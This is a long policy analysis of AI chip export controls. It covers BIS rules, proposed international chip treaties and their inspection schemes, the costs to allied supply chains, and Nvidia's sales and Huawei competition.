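A government that decides who may have AI chips also gains power over other countries' companies, hospitals, universities and armies. Uranium suppliers have some power of this kind, but a country that loses its reactor fuel can burn gas or build wind farms, while one that loses access to advanced chips has no comparable substitute. Under current rules, the United States would hold most of this power, because its foreign direct product rule covers nearly all leading chips. A government could also misuse its control over chips at home, for instance by refusing computing power to companies that support its opponents. The danger would be greater if officials could switch chips off remotely.

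Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government that began by controlling chips would have to keep adding restrictions to stop a capability from spreading, first on open models, then on access to models over the internet, and perhaps on the publication of research. They contrast this with nuclear controls, which did not have to be rebuilt every few years. Their argument is stronger than many slippery-slope arguments because it identifies a mechanism. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a government that wants to keep preventing such models has to watch more people each year.

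Leaving chips uncontrolled would not spread power evenly either. Only a few companies can afford the largest clusters, and Huang told Patel that Nvidia makes sure American AI companies are the first to hear about its new products and the first to get a chance to buy them. A public licensing system with published criteria and a right of appeal might be fairer. But the current system gives foreign buyers little protection, and the Export Control Reform Act makes it hard to challenge BIS in court.

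The danger of abuse depends mostly on how strict the controls are. Remote switches would let a government decide what its neighbours may compute, rather than just know where the chips are, as it would with a register. Sharing authority among several governments would make abuse harder but would require a treaty.

### Which controls survive if a premise fails

Every version of the argument depends on governments being able to count the chips and on rivals not being able to make them easily. If Chinese factories caught up and exported freely, American controls would mostly move sales from Nvidia to Huawei.

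Some kinds of control can still be useful even if one of the other premises is false. If a dangerous model soon needs only a few hundred chips, governments cannot rely on chip limits to stop terrorists for long, but the limits can still delay the spread of new capabilities or keep a rival's largest clusters smaller. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear model, but they call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. If officials cannot recognise dangerous uses, they can still set rules based on quantity or ownership, though these would burden many harmless buyers.

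Controls have to be less burdensome when the harm they address is less certain. A duty to report the resale of 1,000 chips would be worth having even if the risk were moderate, because honest owners could comply easily. A cap on the number of chips India or Brazil may buy needs much stronger evidence. Controls meant to keep rivals from reaching the frontier of AI are the best supported. They require governments to track very large clusters in any country, including allied ones, but they don't justify making a Swiss university apply for a licence to buy 500 H100s.

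## Proposed international agreements on AI chips

Limits on the largest AI clusters would have to apply in allied countries as well as hostile ones, but so far the United States has tried to set them on its own. A government that had negotiated a larger allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule would have had nobody to appeal to when the United States abandoned the rule.

Under an agreement, member states would set the limits together. An international body would inspect data centres, whereas BIS now leaves most checks to exporters. Members that passed inspection could expect to buy chips. The United States would lose some freedom, because it could hardly refuse chips to a member in good standing just to win investment or another concession. Published proposals range from a club of chip exporters to a treaty that would stop everyone, including Americans, from training large models.

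### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear model most closely. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover it. Under the paper's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the standards of a new International AI Agency.

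Members of the proposed international agency would have to keep track of their chips and regulate very large training runs at home, for example by making companies assess the risks first and accept independent tests. The agency would write common standards and check that members followed them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology it supervised, by helping members develop skills and computing infrastructure. Only states that joined and followed the rules could import chips in bulk.

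Belfield thinks this threat would work because chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to rely on a stockpile. He also expects members to have their own reasons to exclude states that refuse to join. A state that let companies train dangerous models without oversight would undercut everyone else's rules, much as a tax haven undercuts other countries' taxes.

Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to found the agreement. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. A country without chip factories could do little to block the agreement, and would join mainly to keep buying chips.

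Belfield expected China to stay outside at first because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing export controls and Western fears of espionage. He argued that the agreement would still improve China's position by letting it gain access to advanced chips, which the 2024 controls denied it, if it accepted checks. This argument has weakened since January 2026, when BIS became willing to consider licences for H200 sales to China without requiring international inspections.

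To detect cheating, members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would check random samples, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. This should work well against companies with a lot to lose, such as Microsoft, but poorly against shell companies that have already closed. The registry would also start with gaps. In 2024 Belfield considered smuggling fairly insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate suggests otherwise.

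Members would begin withholding chips from outsiders only in the fourth and last phase, after the registry, the audits and new security features in the chips. Full inspections could take even longer. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

### Export limits set by a common council

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues argue that governments should be able to halt large training runs anywhere in the world. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They propose a Global AI Oversight Council, which would decide how powerful a chip must be to need a licence, sort buyers into classes and set a chip limit for each class. National agencies would then decide individual licence applications. BIS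 would keep its licensing officers but would no longer set the limits they apply.

Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the exact limits to the council, but give as examples 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. A cluster just under the speed limit could pass the training limit in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to find out what large clusters were doing as well as how large they were.

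Governments would also limit chip production through quotas for manufacturers in places such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's limits on the production of controlled medicines, and to the oil cartel OPEC. Quotas would slow the growth of the largest clusters, but they would also tend to raise prices, making the agreement less attractive to countries that want chips.

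The chip-making countries would apply the council's classes to every buyer, including countries that stayed out. A country's best reason to join would be to influence how the council classified it. To detect cheating, auditors would compare each factory's reported output with customs records and with the chips installed in data centres. Some of these checks would be unannounced. An international body might have no legal power over a state that cheated, but supplier countries could deny that state chips, design software and the updates that chips need.

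China's role in the council would depend on who convened it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, and China is a member only of the UN. A G7 council would look much like today's American controls, but with more countries signed on. A UN council would let China help write the limits on its own purchases, which might persuade it to accept them but could also lead to deadlock.

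The council is modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods and license their own exports. They decide by consensus, and Russia, a member, has used that rule to block new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. Their fifteen-article draft treaty would forbid anyone to build it until researchers knew how to do so safely, which the group thinks could take decades. The treaty would therefore limit what all countries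 may train, whereas the other two designs mainly determine who may buy chips.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance | 7 days |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Members must prevent it | 73 days |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Members must prevent it | 2 years |
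| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | The owner must keep them at a declared and monitored site | – |

The times assume that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their full speed. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example exceeds the absolute limit by a factor of twelve. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

The treaty's limit of sixteen H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, is far lower than any threshold in American rules. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 47 times as high. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the treaty's limit. Their owner could keep the chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

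Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips partly because so few would take a very long time to reach the banned training size. But as methods improve, 16 chips could train increasingly capable models, so the treaty would also ban research into faster AI chips and research that made general-purpose models much better or cheaper to train. This follows logically from the threefold annual fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability, but governments would have to police research as well as hardware.

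### How inspectors would enforce the draft treaty

Members would have 120 days to find their chip stocks, move them to declared sites and submit a register, which they would then update every 90 days. They would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

At each site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared computations to check the results. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that merely running the models of the time would do little to bring superintelligence closer, but they warned that inspectors would need more intrusive checks if models became able to do much of the AI research themselves.

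Members could request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Members would also use satellites and spies, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

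A cheat could exploit this by hiding, for example, 15 H100s in each of 100 buildings. If all 1,500 chips worked together as efficiently as in one data centre, they would pass the absolute training limit in about eight days. Slow connections between the buildings would make this take longer, although Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. The draft treaty forbids linking small stocks in this way, but satellites would not reveal it. Sales records and whistleblowers would probably have a better chance of exposing it.

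### Members, outsiders and the place of China

China would be a party to this treaty from the start. It and the United States would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could veto decisions of the technical body. They could add other countries to the council. They could also amend the treaty without the consent of ordinary members.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Members could buy chipmaking machines only if the whole Executive Council consented, because Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

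A non-member that used existing chips to work towards superintelligence would face sanctions first. If those failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that cheated could face the same measures. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip stocks and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing state give anything up, so North Korea was able to keep its plutonium when it withdrew.

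Taiwan poses a difficulty because it makes most of the world's leading AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect those sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

### Would a middle-income country join?

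Suppose a country without chip factories has enough money for 20,000 H100s, and count the value of having them as 1. If it joins, it expects to receive the chips with probability p, while inspections and limits on their use cost it c. If it stays out and buys Chinese chips with the same money, it gets a fraction f of the computing power. It does better to join if:

p − c > f

The figures below are only illustrative.

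| Situation | p | c | Value of joining | Value of staying out (f) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable suppliers, weak Chinese chips | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Join |
| Reliable suppliers, good Chinese chips | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Stay out |
| Unreliable suppliers, weak Chinese chips | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Stay out |
| China is a member and sells nothing to outsiders | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | Join |

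An f of 0.4 fits Dwarkesh Patel's comparison of Huawei's 910C with the H200, if the two chips cost about the same. In the third row, the country stays out even though Chinese chips are poor, because it doubts that the guarantee will last, a doubt that would be reasonable after the AI Diffusion Rule. In the fourth row, which resembles the draft treaty, the limits are much more burdensome, but the country joins because it cannot buy chips anywhere else.

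Belfield expected China to stay outside his proposed agreement. If it does, each improvement in Chinese chips would make the agreement less attractive, so China's membership matters more than how generous the terms are.

The country also has options that the formula leaves out. Under the draft treaty, it could stay outside and rent monitored chips in a member's data centre, unless members also banned this. Today it could apply to BIS for a licence without signing anything. To make joining worthwhile, exporters would have to treat members clearly better than outsiders, which would mean refusing some friendly countries that disliked inspections.

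A government might still join for its own safety. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no plans for a bomb and mainly wanted their neighbours not to have one. If governments came to fear AI in the same way, they might accept inspections even if they got few or no chips in return. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders are not yet worried enough.

### Resentment, new factories and great-power vetoes

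Belfield accepts that critics could attack his proposed agreement among suppliers, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market and will continue, so an agreement would at least offer a way to earn access. This is a reasonable argument for Saudi Arabia, which needs American licences anyway, but a weak one for Switzerland, which can buy chips without a destination-based licence and would gain little from submitting to inspections.

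Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together in a public-private partnership. This could increase resentment, because countries outside the partnership would accept limits on their own training while a smaller group built the most powerful systems.

Countries that cannot rely on foreign chips also have a reason to build their own factories. Belfield replied in 2024 that existing controls already create this incentive, and that an independent supply chain is years if not decades away. Jensen Huang's later claims about Huawei's output, if true, suggest a shorter wait. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor every chip factory, that production stop wherever monitoring is impossible, and that the Executive Council be able to cap world output. A country such as India would then need permission from both Washington and Beijing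 to develop an AI chip industry. Iran's dispute over uranium enrichment suggests that countries would resist this requirement.

Great powers might also exempt themselves. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own secret site. On paper the treaty is still fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both countries would obey the same training limits as everyone else. A Chinese inspector would have to approve medium-sized training runs in California in writing, which may be the hardest clause for Congress to accept.

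Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite rule. Its inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop them, and the accused country has no vote. The draft treaty's main remedy is to have the United States and China keep spying on each other and receive everything the technical body learns, so that each could respond to cheating without the other's consent. The threat of bombing would frighten a small country with a hidden data centre, but the United States and China could not easily use it against each other because both have nuclear weapons.

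### Official moves by late 2026

No government appears to have proposed an agreement like any of these. The closest thing to a first step toward Belfield's agency is a network of public AI safety institutes, which ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. Its members planned to test models together and share information, but not to count chips, and China was not a member.

Scher and colleagues outline gradual steps towards their treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, then open secure channels between officials, confidentially share the locations of their data centres and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps.

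The two governments have taken a small step in this direction. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, with the next exchange due by November. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Officials can warn each other about an accident without limiting or counting their chips. Seven weeks after the announcement, BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, so the dialogue evidently did not stop Washington from tightening its controls alone.

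Talks of this kind can lead to limits, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their crisis hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. Congress could take Belfield's first step sooner, and without other countries' agreement, by passing the Chip Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips.

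## What wider controls cost allied supply chains

Without an international agreement, the United States has to control AI chips through its own licences, yet companies in allied and friendly countries do most of the manufacturing. A licence requirement for Taiwan or South Korea would therefore interfere with making chips as well as selling them. It could also annoy governments whose help Washington needs to keep chipmaking machines out of China.

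### One server, from design to delivery

Nvidia designs its B300 chip with American software and sends the layout to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers using ASML's machines. In the next step, called packaging, a factory joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korea. Contract manufacturers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere build the packaged chips into servers and ship them to data centres.

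Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* lists eleven companies that supply Nvidia with chips, memory, packaging, testing or the boards under the chips. Five are Taiwanese, three South Korean, two American and one Japanese. Only the two American companies are from a NATO country.

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. Many of those inputs are chemicals, parts and machines, which a control on AI chips would not restrict. The table shows how a rule covering every country outside NATO, with no exceptions, would affect some of the main shipments.

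| Shipment | US licence needed under a pure NATO rule? |
|---|---|
| Chip layout, California to Taiwan | Yes, if the rule covered chip technology, as current controls do |
| Lithography machine, Netherlands to Taiwan | No, since it is not an AI chip |
| High-bandwidth memory, South Korea to Taiwan | Yes, if the rule covered everything in entry 3A090 |
| Processors made in Arizona, sent to Taiwan for packaging | Yes |
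| Packaged chips, Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico | Yes |
| Finished server, Mexico to Texas or Poland | No |
| Finished server, Mexico to Switzerland | Yes |

A Polish data centre could buy the server without a licence, but the companies making it might need several before they could finish it.

The licences would cause less delay than the number of shipments suggests, because BIS usually issues a licence for four years and one licence can cover many shipments to the same company. Most delays would come at the start and whenever a manufacturer changed suppliers. But even a short stoppage would be expensive. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $8.3 billion a week.

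### The exception for manufacturing

BIS anticipated this problem when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which included License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing for private companies that need chips for design, manufacturing or storage but not for training models. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept this exception in November 2026 when it deleted the rule's exceptions for small orders and top-tier companies.

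Exporters currently have little need for the exception in Taiwan or South Korea, because exports to those destinations don't require a licence. It matters more in Malaysia, which has a large chip-packaging industry. A Taiwanese company that assembles servers in Penang can receive B300s under the exception, but a data centre next door with the same owner needs a licence.

A NATO rule with the same exception would spare most of the factories and so address the worst of the supply-chain problem, but it would do less for buyers in those countries. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and companies would install more than 260,000 of its chips, including 50,000 at Samsung, which makes memory for Nvidia. Under a NATO rule, Samsung could receive Nvidia's chips to test its memory with them, but would need American permission to train a model on them.

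The exception also creates a risk of diversion. A smuggler could pose as a server assembler, and a warehouse full of chips in Penang is lawful as long as someone eventually builds them into servers. BIS has to rely on the factories' stock records to know whether that happens.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires licences at the factory. Since January 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. BIS let them do so by relying on a designer it had approved, an approved packaging company, or a designer that met its criteria for being "authorized". In November 2026 it reduced these options for chips designed in countries that need a licence for AI chips. BIS said the aim was to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

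A related restriction affects Israeli chip designers, because the location of their headquarters disqualifies them from being "authorized". Suppose an Israeli start-up and a German one each design an AI chip and have TSMC make it. TSMC needs a licence to ship the Israeli chips to any country, unless BIS has individually approved the designer. It can ship the German chips to most allied countries without a licence. Holland & Knight expects designers in the Israeli company's position to "immediately experience disruption". An exception for manufacturing in friendly countries doesn't obviously help them, because they would still need to get their own chips out of the factory.

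### What allies can control themselves

The foreign direct product rule gives BIS legal power over a shipment from Taiwan to Mexico, but American officials cannot search a Taiwanese warehouse without Taiwan's consent. They also rely on other governments to control the machines and materials made in their countries. Allies can usually do this, though with weaker tools than the United States has.

The European Union cannot order its members to control chip technology that the international lists leave out, but Article 9 of its export regulation lets each member control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used that article in June 2023 to require licences for more chipmaking machines. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

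Allies have more trouble restricting particular buyers. CSIS found that EU countries have to use sanctions powers to do this, and that Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In early 2025 no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip companies in the way the United States had. Taiwan moved closer to the US approach that June by adding Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own control list.

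Joint action on export controls is slow. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement usually add items to their common list only once a year, and CSIS says a new entry can take up to three years, while Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures directed against any one state, so the United States could not use the arrangement for controls aimed openly at China.

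If allies stopped cooperating, the United States would lose their help in keeping advanced chipmaking machines from China, as well as their customs checks. The case for chip controls assumes that Chinese companies cannot easily make equally good chips, and that depends partly on the Dutch and Japanese governments refusing to let them buy the best machines. After the first controls in 2022, a US official told Reuters that they would become less effective over time unless other countries joined. In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she had to make sure that China could not simply buy the goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe.

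Allied governments already face pressure from China for cooperating with American export controls. In March 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Dutch alignment with the controls would "not be without consequences", according to CSIS. The United States has sometimes rewarded this cooperation. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. An AI chip rule based on NATO membership would treat the two countries differently, because only the Netherlands is a member, even though both had done what the United States had asked.

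Extra paperwork probably wouldn't lead Japan to let its companies sell advanced machines to China, since Japan and Taiwan have their own reasons to fear a better-armed China. Cooperation seems more likely to weaken slowly, with officials taking longer to answer American tips about smuggling or declining to tighten a control when Washington asks. The United States could easily ignore this loss because nobody would be able to measure it.

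### How governments reacted

On the day BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern that it restricted some EU members. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government lobbied to have the country's limits lifted, and Swiss officials also raised their country's position with Washington. Morrison Foerster writes that the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and allies, though administration officials also had many objections of their own.

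A project in Portugal shows how soon the limits might have mattered. In October 2025 the British cloud company Nscale announced that it would install about 12,600 of Nvidia's newest chips in Sines for Microsoft. At a TPP of about 54,000 each, the chips total 680 million, or 86 per cent of what BIS would have licensed for all of Portugal over three years. The companies could have sought approval as data-centre operators instead, as BIS intended, but a Portuguese company with a similar plan would have had a harder time.

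The countries listed in November 2026 have been more accommodating. Singapore offered its help the next day, and Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply. He told Reuters that the new rules would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also asked Washington to clarify the rules, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once he had an answer.

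Two weeks later, however, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of what BIS wants, since American-owned buyers in Malaysia are the ones that don't need a licence to receive chips. BIS can enforce its licence requirement against exporters without his agreement, but it will find it much harder to learn who is using a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor if the Malaysian government won't help.

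In late November Malaysian minister Johari said his ministry had no details from data-centre operators about their Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information, and a company that only rents out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will cover only GPUs under US controls. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

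The predicted damage to Malaysia's economy is modest so far. In CIMB Bank's worst case, data centres suffer six months of disruption and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The loss would be concentrated, though, because data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

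Brazil had been trying to attract the same kind of investment, and in September 2025 its government offered tax relief for new data centres. The November rule makes that relief worth less to Brazilian and European investors than to American ones.

China's commerce ministry objected more strongly than any of the five. It said the United States had departed from the consensus reached by the two countries' leaders and was disrupting the global chip supply chain, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

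### Does a sold-out seller lose sales?

Opponents of wide controls say that American companies will lose customers, have less money for research, and eventually fall behind foreign competitors that grow by serving those customers. This argument depends on lost sales, but Nvidia currently has more orders than it can fill.

If Nvidia can make S chips in a year, buyers want D, and BIS refuses licences for R of them, Nvidia loses this many sales:

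lost sales = min(S, D) − min(S, D − R)

Suppose buyers want 1.2 million chips and BIS refuses 150,000:

| Chips Nvidia can make | Sales without refusals | Sales with refusals | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | None |
| 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.05 million | 50,000 |
| 1.3 million | 1.2 million | 1.05 million | 150,000 |

In the first row, Nvidia sells the refused chips to someone else. It might still lose some money, because buyers who face less competition can hold out for a lower price.

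Nvidia's position in late 2026 resembles the first row. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said in November that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. Quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70 to 75 per cent. For the current quarter, Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

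Nvidia depends much less on China for income than it used to. Customers headquartered there accounted for $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of revenue, in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). In the following quarter Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its Hopper data-centre products to China, according to Global Times, or about 2 per cent of revenue. If Nvidia can double its sales while largely losing a once-major market, blocked sales to Malaysia or Brazil are unlikely to hurt it this year.

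The US government has also treated the chips as scarce. To sell H200s to China under the January 2026 policy, exporters must show that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits shipments of each product to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. When BIS refuses a foreign order while chips are scarce, some American buyer probably gets its chips sooner.

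The claim about research money is weaker still for Nvidia. The company made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter and expects operating expenses, which include research, of about $11 billion in the following quarter, so it could afford far more research than it does. A smaller chip designer, particularly an Israeli one, has a stronger complaint if it depends on a few foreign customers.

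Opponents can reply that none of this will last, and they have some evidence. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* reports that Kress told investors, "Our supply is growing." By the end of October, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and $203 billion of that falls in its next financial year. If demand weakened after Nvidia had bought the parts, it would be in the third row of the table and would lose a sale with each refusal. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, expects the next round of orders to depend on how much customers earn from AI once their data centres are running.

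A rule made during a shortage may well stay in force after the shortage ends. BIS could reduce this risk by reviewing the country list when supply catches up with demand, but it has not promised to. Customers may not come back either, because a company that has spent two years adapting its software to another chip has a reason to keep buying that chip.

### Buying from Huawei, or making chips at home

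Customers can turn to China only if it has chips to sell them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. If each has a third to a half of an H200's performance, as Patel suggested, they would match 200,000 to 300,000 H200s, roughly half the number of Nvidia chips that the United Arab Emirates alone plans to import each year. Huang later said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips, which suggests higher output, but he had an interest in making Huawei sound formidable and did not say which chips he was counting.

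Chinese companies also seem to want most of the chips Huawei makes. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* describes a Reuters analysis of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found plans and sites worth over $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia processors. That sum includes buildings and power supplies. Companies would have little reason to plan around Nvidia chips they might never receive if they had plenty of good domestic ones.

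Exports have been tiny by comparison. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only small numbers of an older chip, the 910B. Two months earlier a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI project with 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement almost immediately. The Malaysian case suggests that political pressure can keep a country from switching even when it has been offered the chips.

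Huang has argued that American controls helped Chinese competitors, and he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The fall shows that Chinese companies will buy domestic chips when they cannot get American ones. But China's government is determined to build a chip industry, and its home market is large enough to support one. The Chinese case therefore does not show that a Brazilian cloud company could or would replace American chips in the same way.

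Buyers are more likely to substitute other chips for American ones when running models than when training them. In June 2026 China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei said they had tested Huawei chips on a live telecoms network for tasks such as writing code, according to Global Times. A country that mostly wants to run open models, and can accept somewhat slower answers, could perhaps manage with such chips if Huawei had enough to export. In that case American controls could lose much of their force within a few years, and suppliers would still have lost sales.

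Countries that design their own chips would still depend on the same suppliers. An Indian or Brazilian company could design an AI chip but would probably have TSMC or Samsung make it, so the foreign direct product rule would apply. Building a leading chip factory takes many years and requires Dutch lithography machines. The more immediate threat to Nvidia comes from its largest customers, who design chips for their data centres. When investors asked Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, about that competition in November, she largely avoided the question. If Amazon or Google took sales from Nvidia, the United States as a whole would lose little.

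### Four changes of direction

Foreign buyers have faced four changes in US policy since January 2025: the end of worldwide licensing, easier sales to China, the short-lived draft worldwide rule and the November 2026 rule. In February 2026, just after the US had eased sales to China, a Malaysian company could hardly have predicted whether the next rule would tighten or loosen controls.

Smaller changes have caused trouble too. In April 2026 BIS postponed a deadline in its rules for chip factories, with the postponement due to be published only four days before the original deadline. When the November rule took effect, companies had 30 days to deliver goods already in transit. The split WilmerHale detected between US agencies gives buyers another reason to wonder whether the rule will survive.

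This uncertainty costs money even if BIS never refuses a licence. Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur must spend $300 million on land, buildings and electricity before its chips arrive. If there is a 10 per cent chance that BIS refuses the licence, and a refusal would leave the site worth half what it cost, the expected loss is $15 million. The same project in Japan would avoid that loss, so the operator might build there instead, and Malaysia would lose the investment.

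Sellers may also refuse more orders than the law requires. In November Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its compliance staff report directly. That was sensible given the allegations about Megaspeed. But compliance officers get more blame for approving a smuggler than credit for approving a harmless customer in Jakarta, so they will probably turn away some honest buyers.

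Washington changed its policy on China as well, with even less warning to buyers there, so the changes of direction don't all count against wide controls. A mild worldwide licence requirement that stayed the same for ten years might cost allies less than a short country list that the Commerce Secretary can extend at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. It would be more convincing if it published the conditions under which a country comes off the list, so that Malaysia could work towards meeting them and its investors could plan accordingly.

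## What wider controls mean for research access

Universities and public laboratories have less money and fewer lawyers than the cloud companies that buy most AI chips, so a licence requirement that is a minor burden for Microsoft could stop a research project. The harm to research depends on how many chips researchers use and whether they need to own them.

### How many chips researchers have

The New York Times reported in June 2025 that University of Oxford researchers had found AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations could rent. The count covers commercial clouds and excludes public supercomputers, but those are a shrinking part of the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in large AI clusters had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent.

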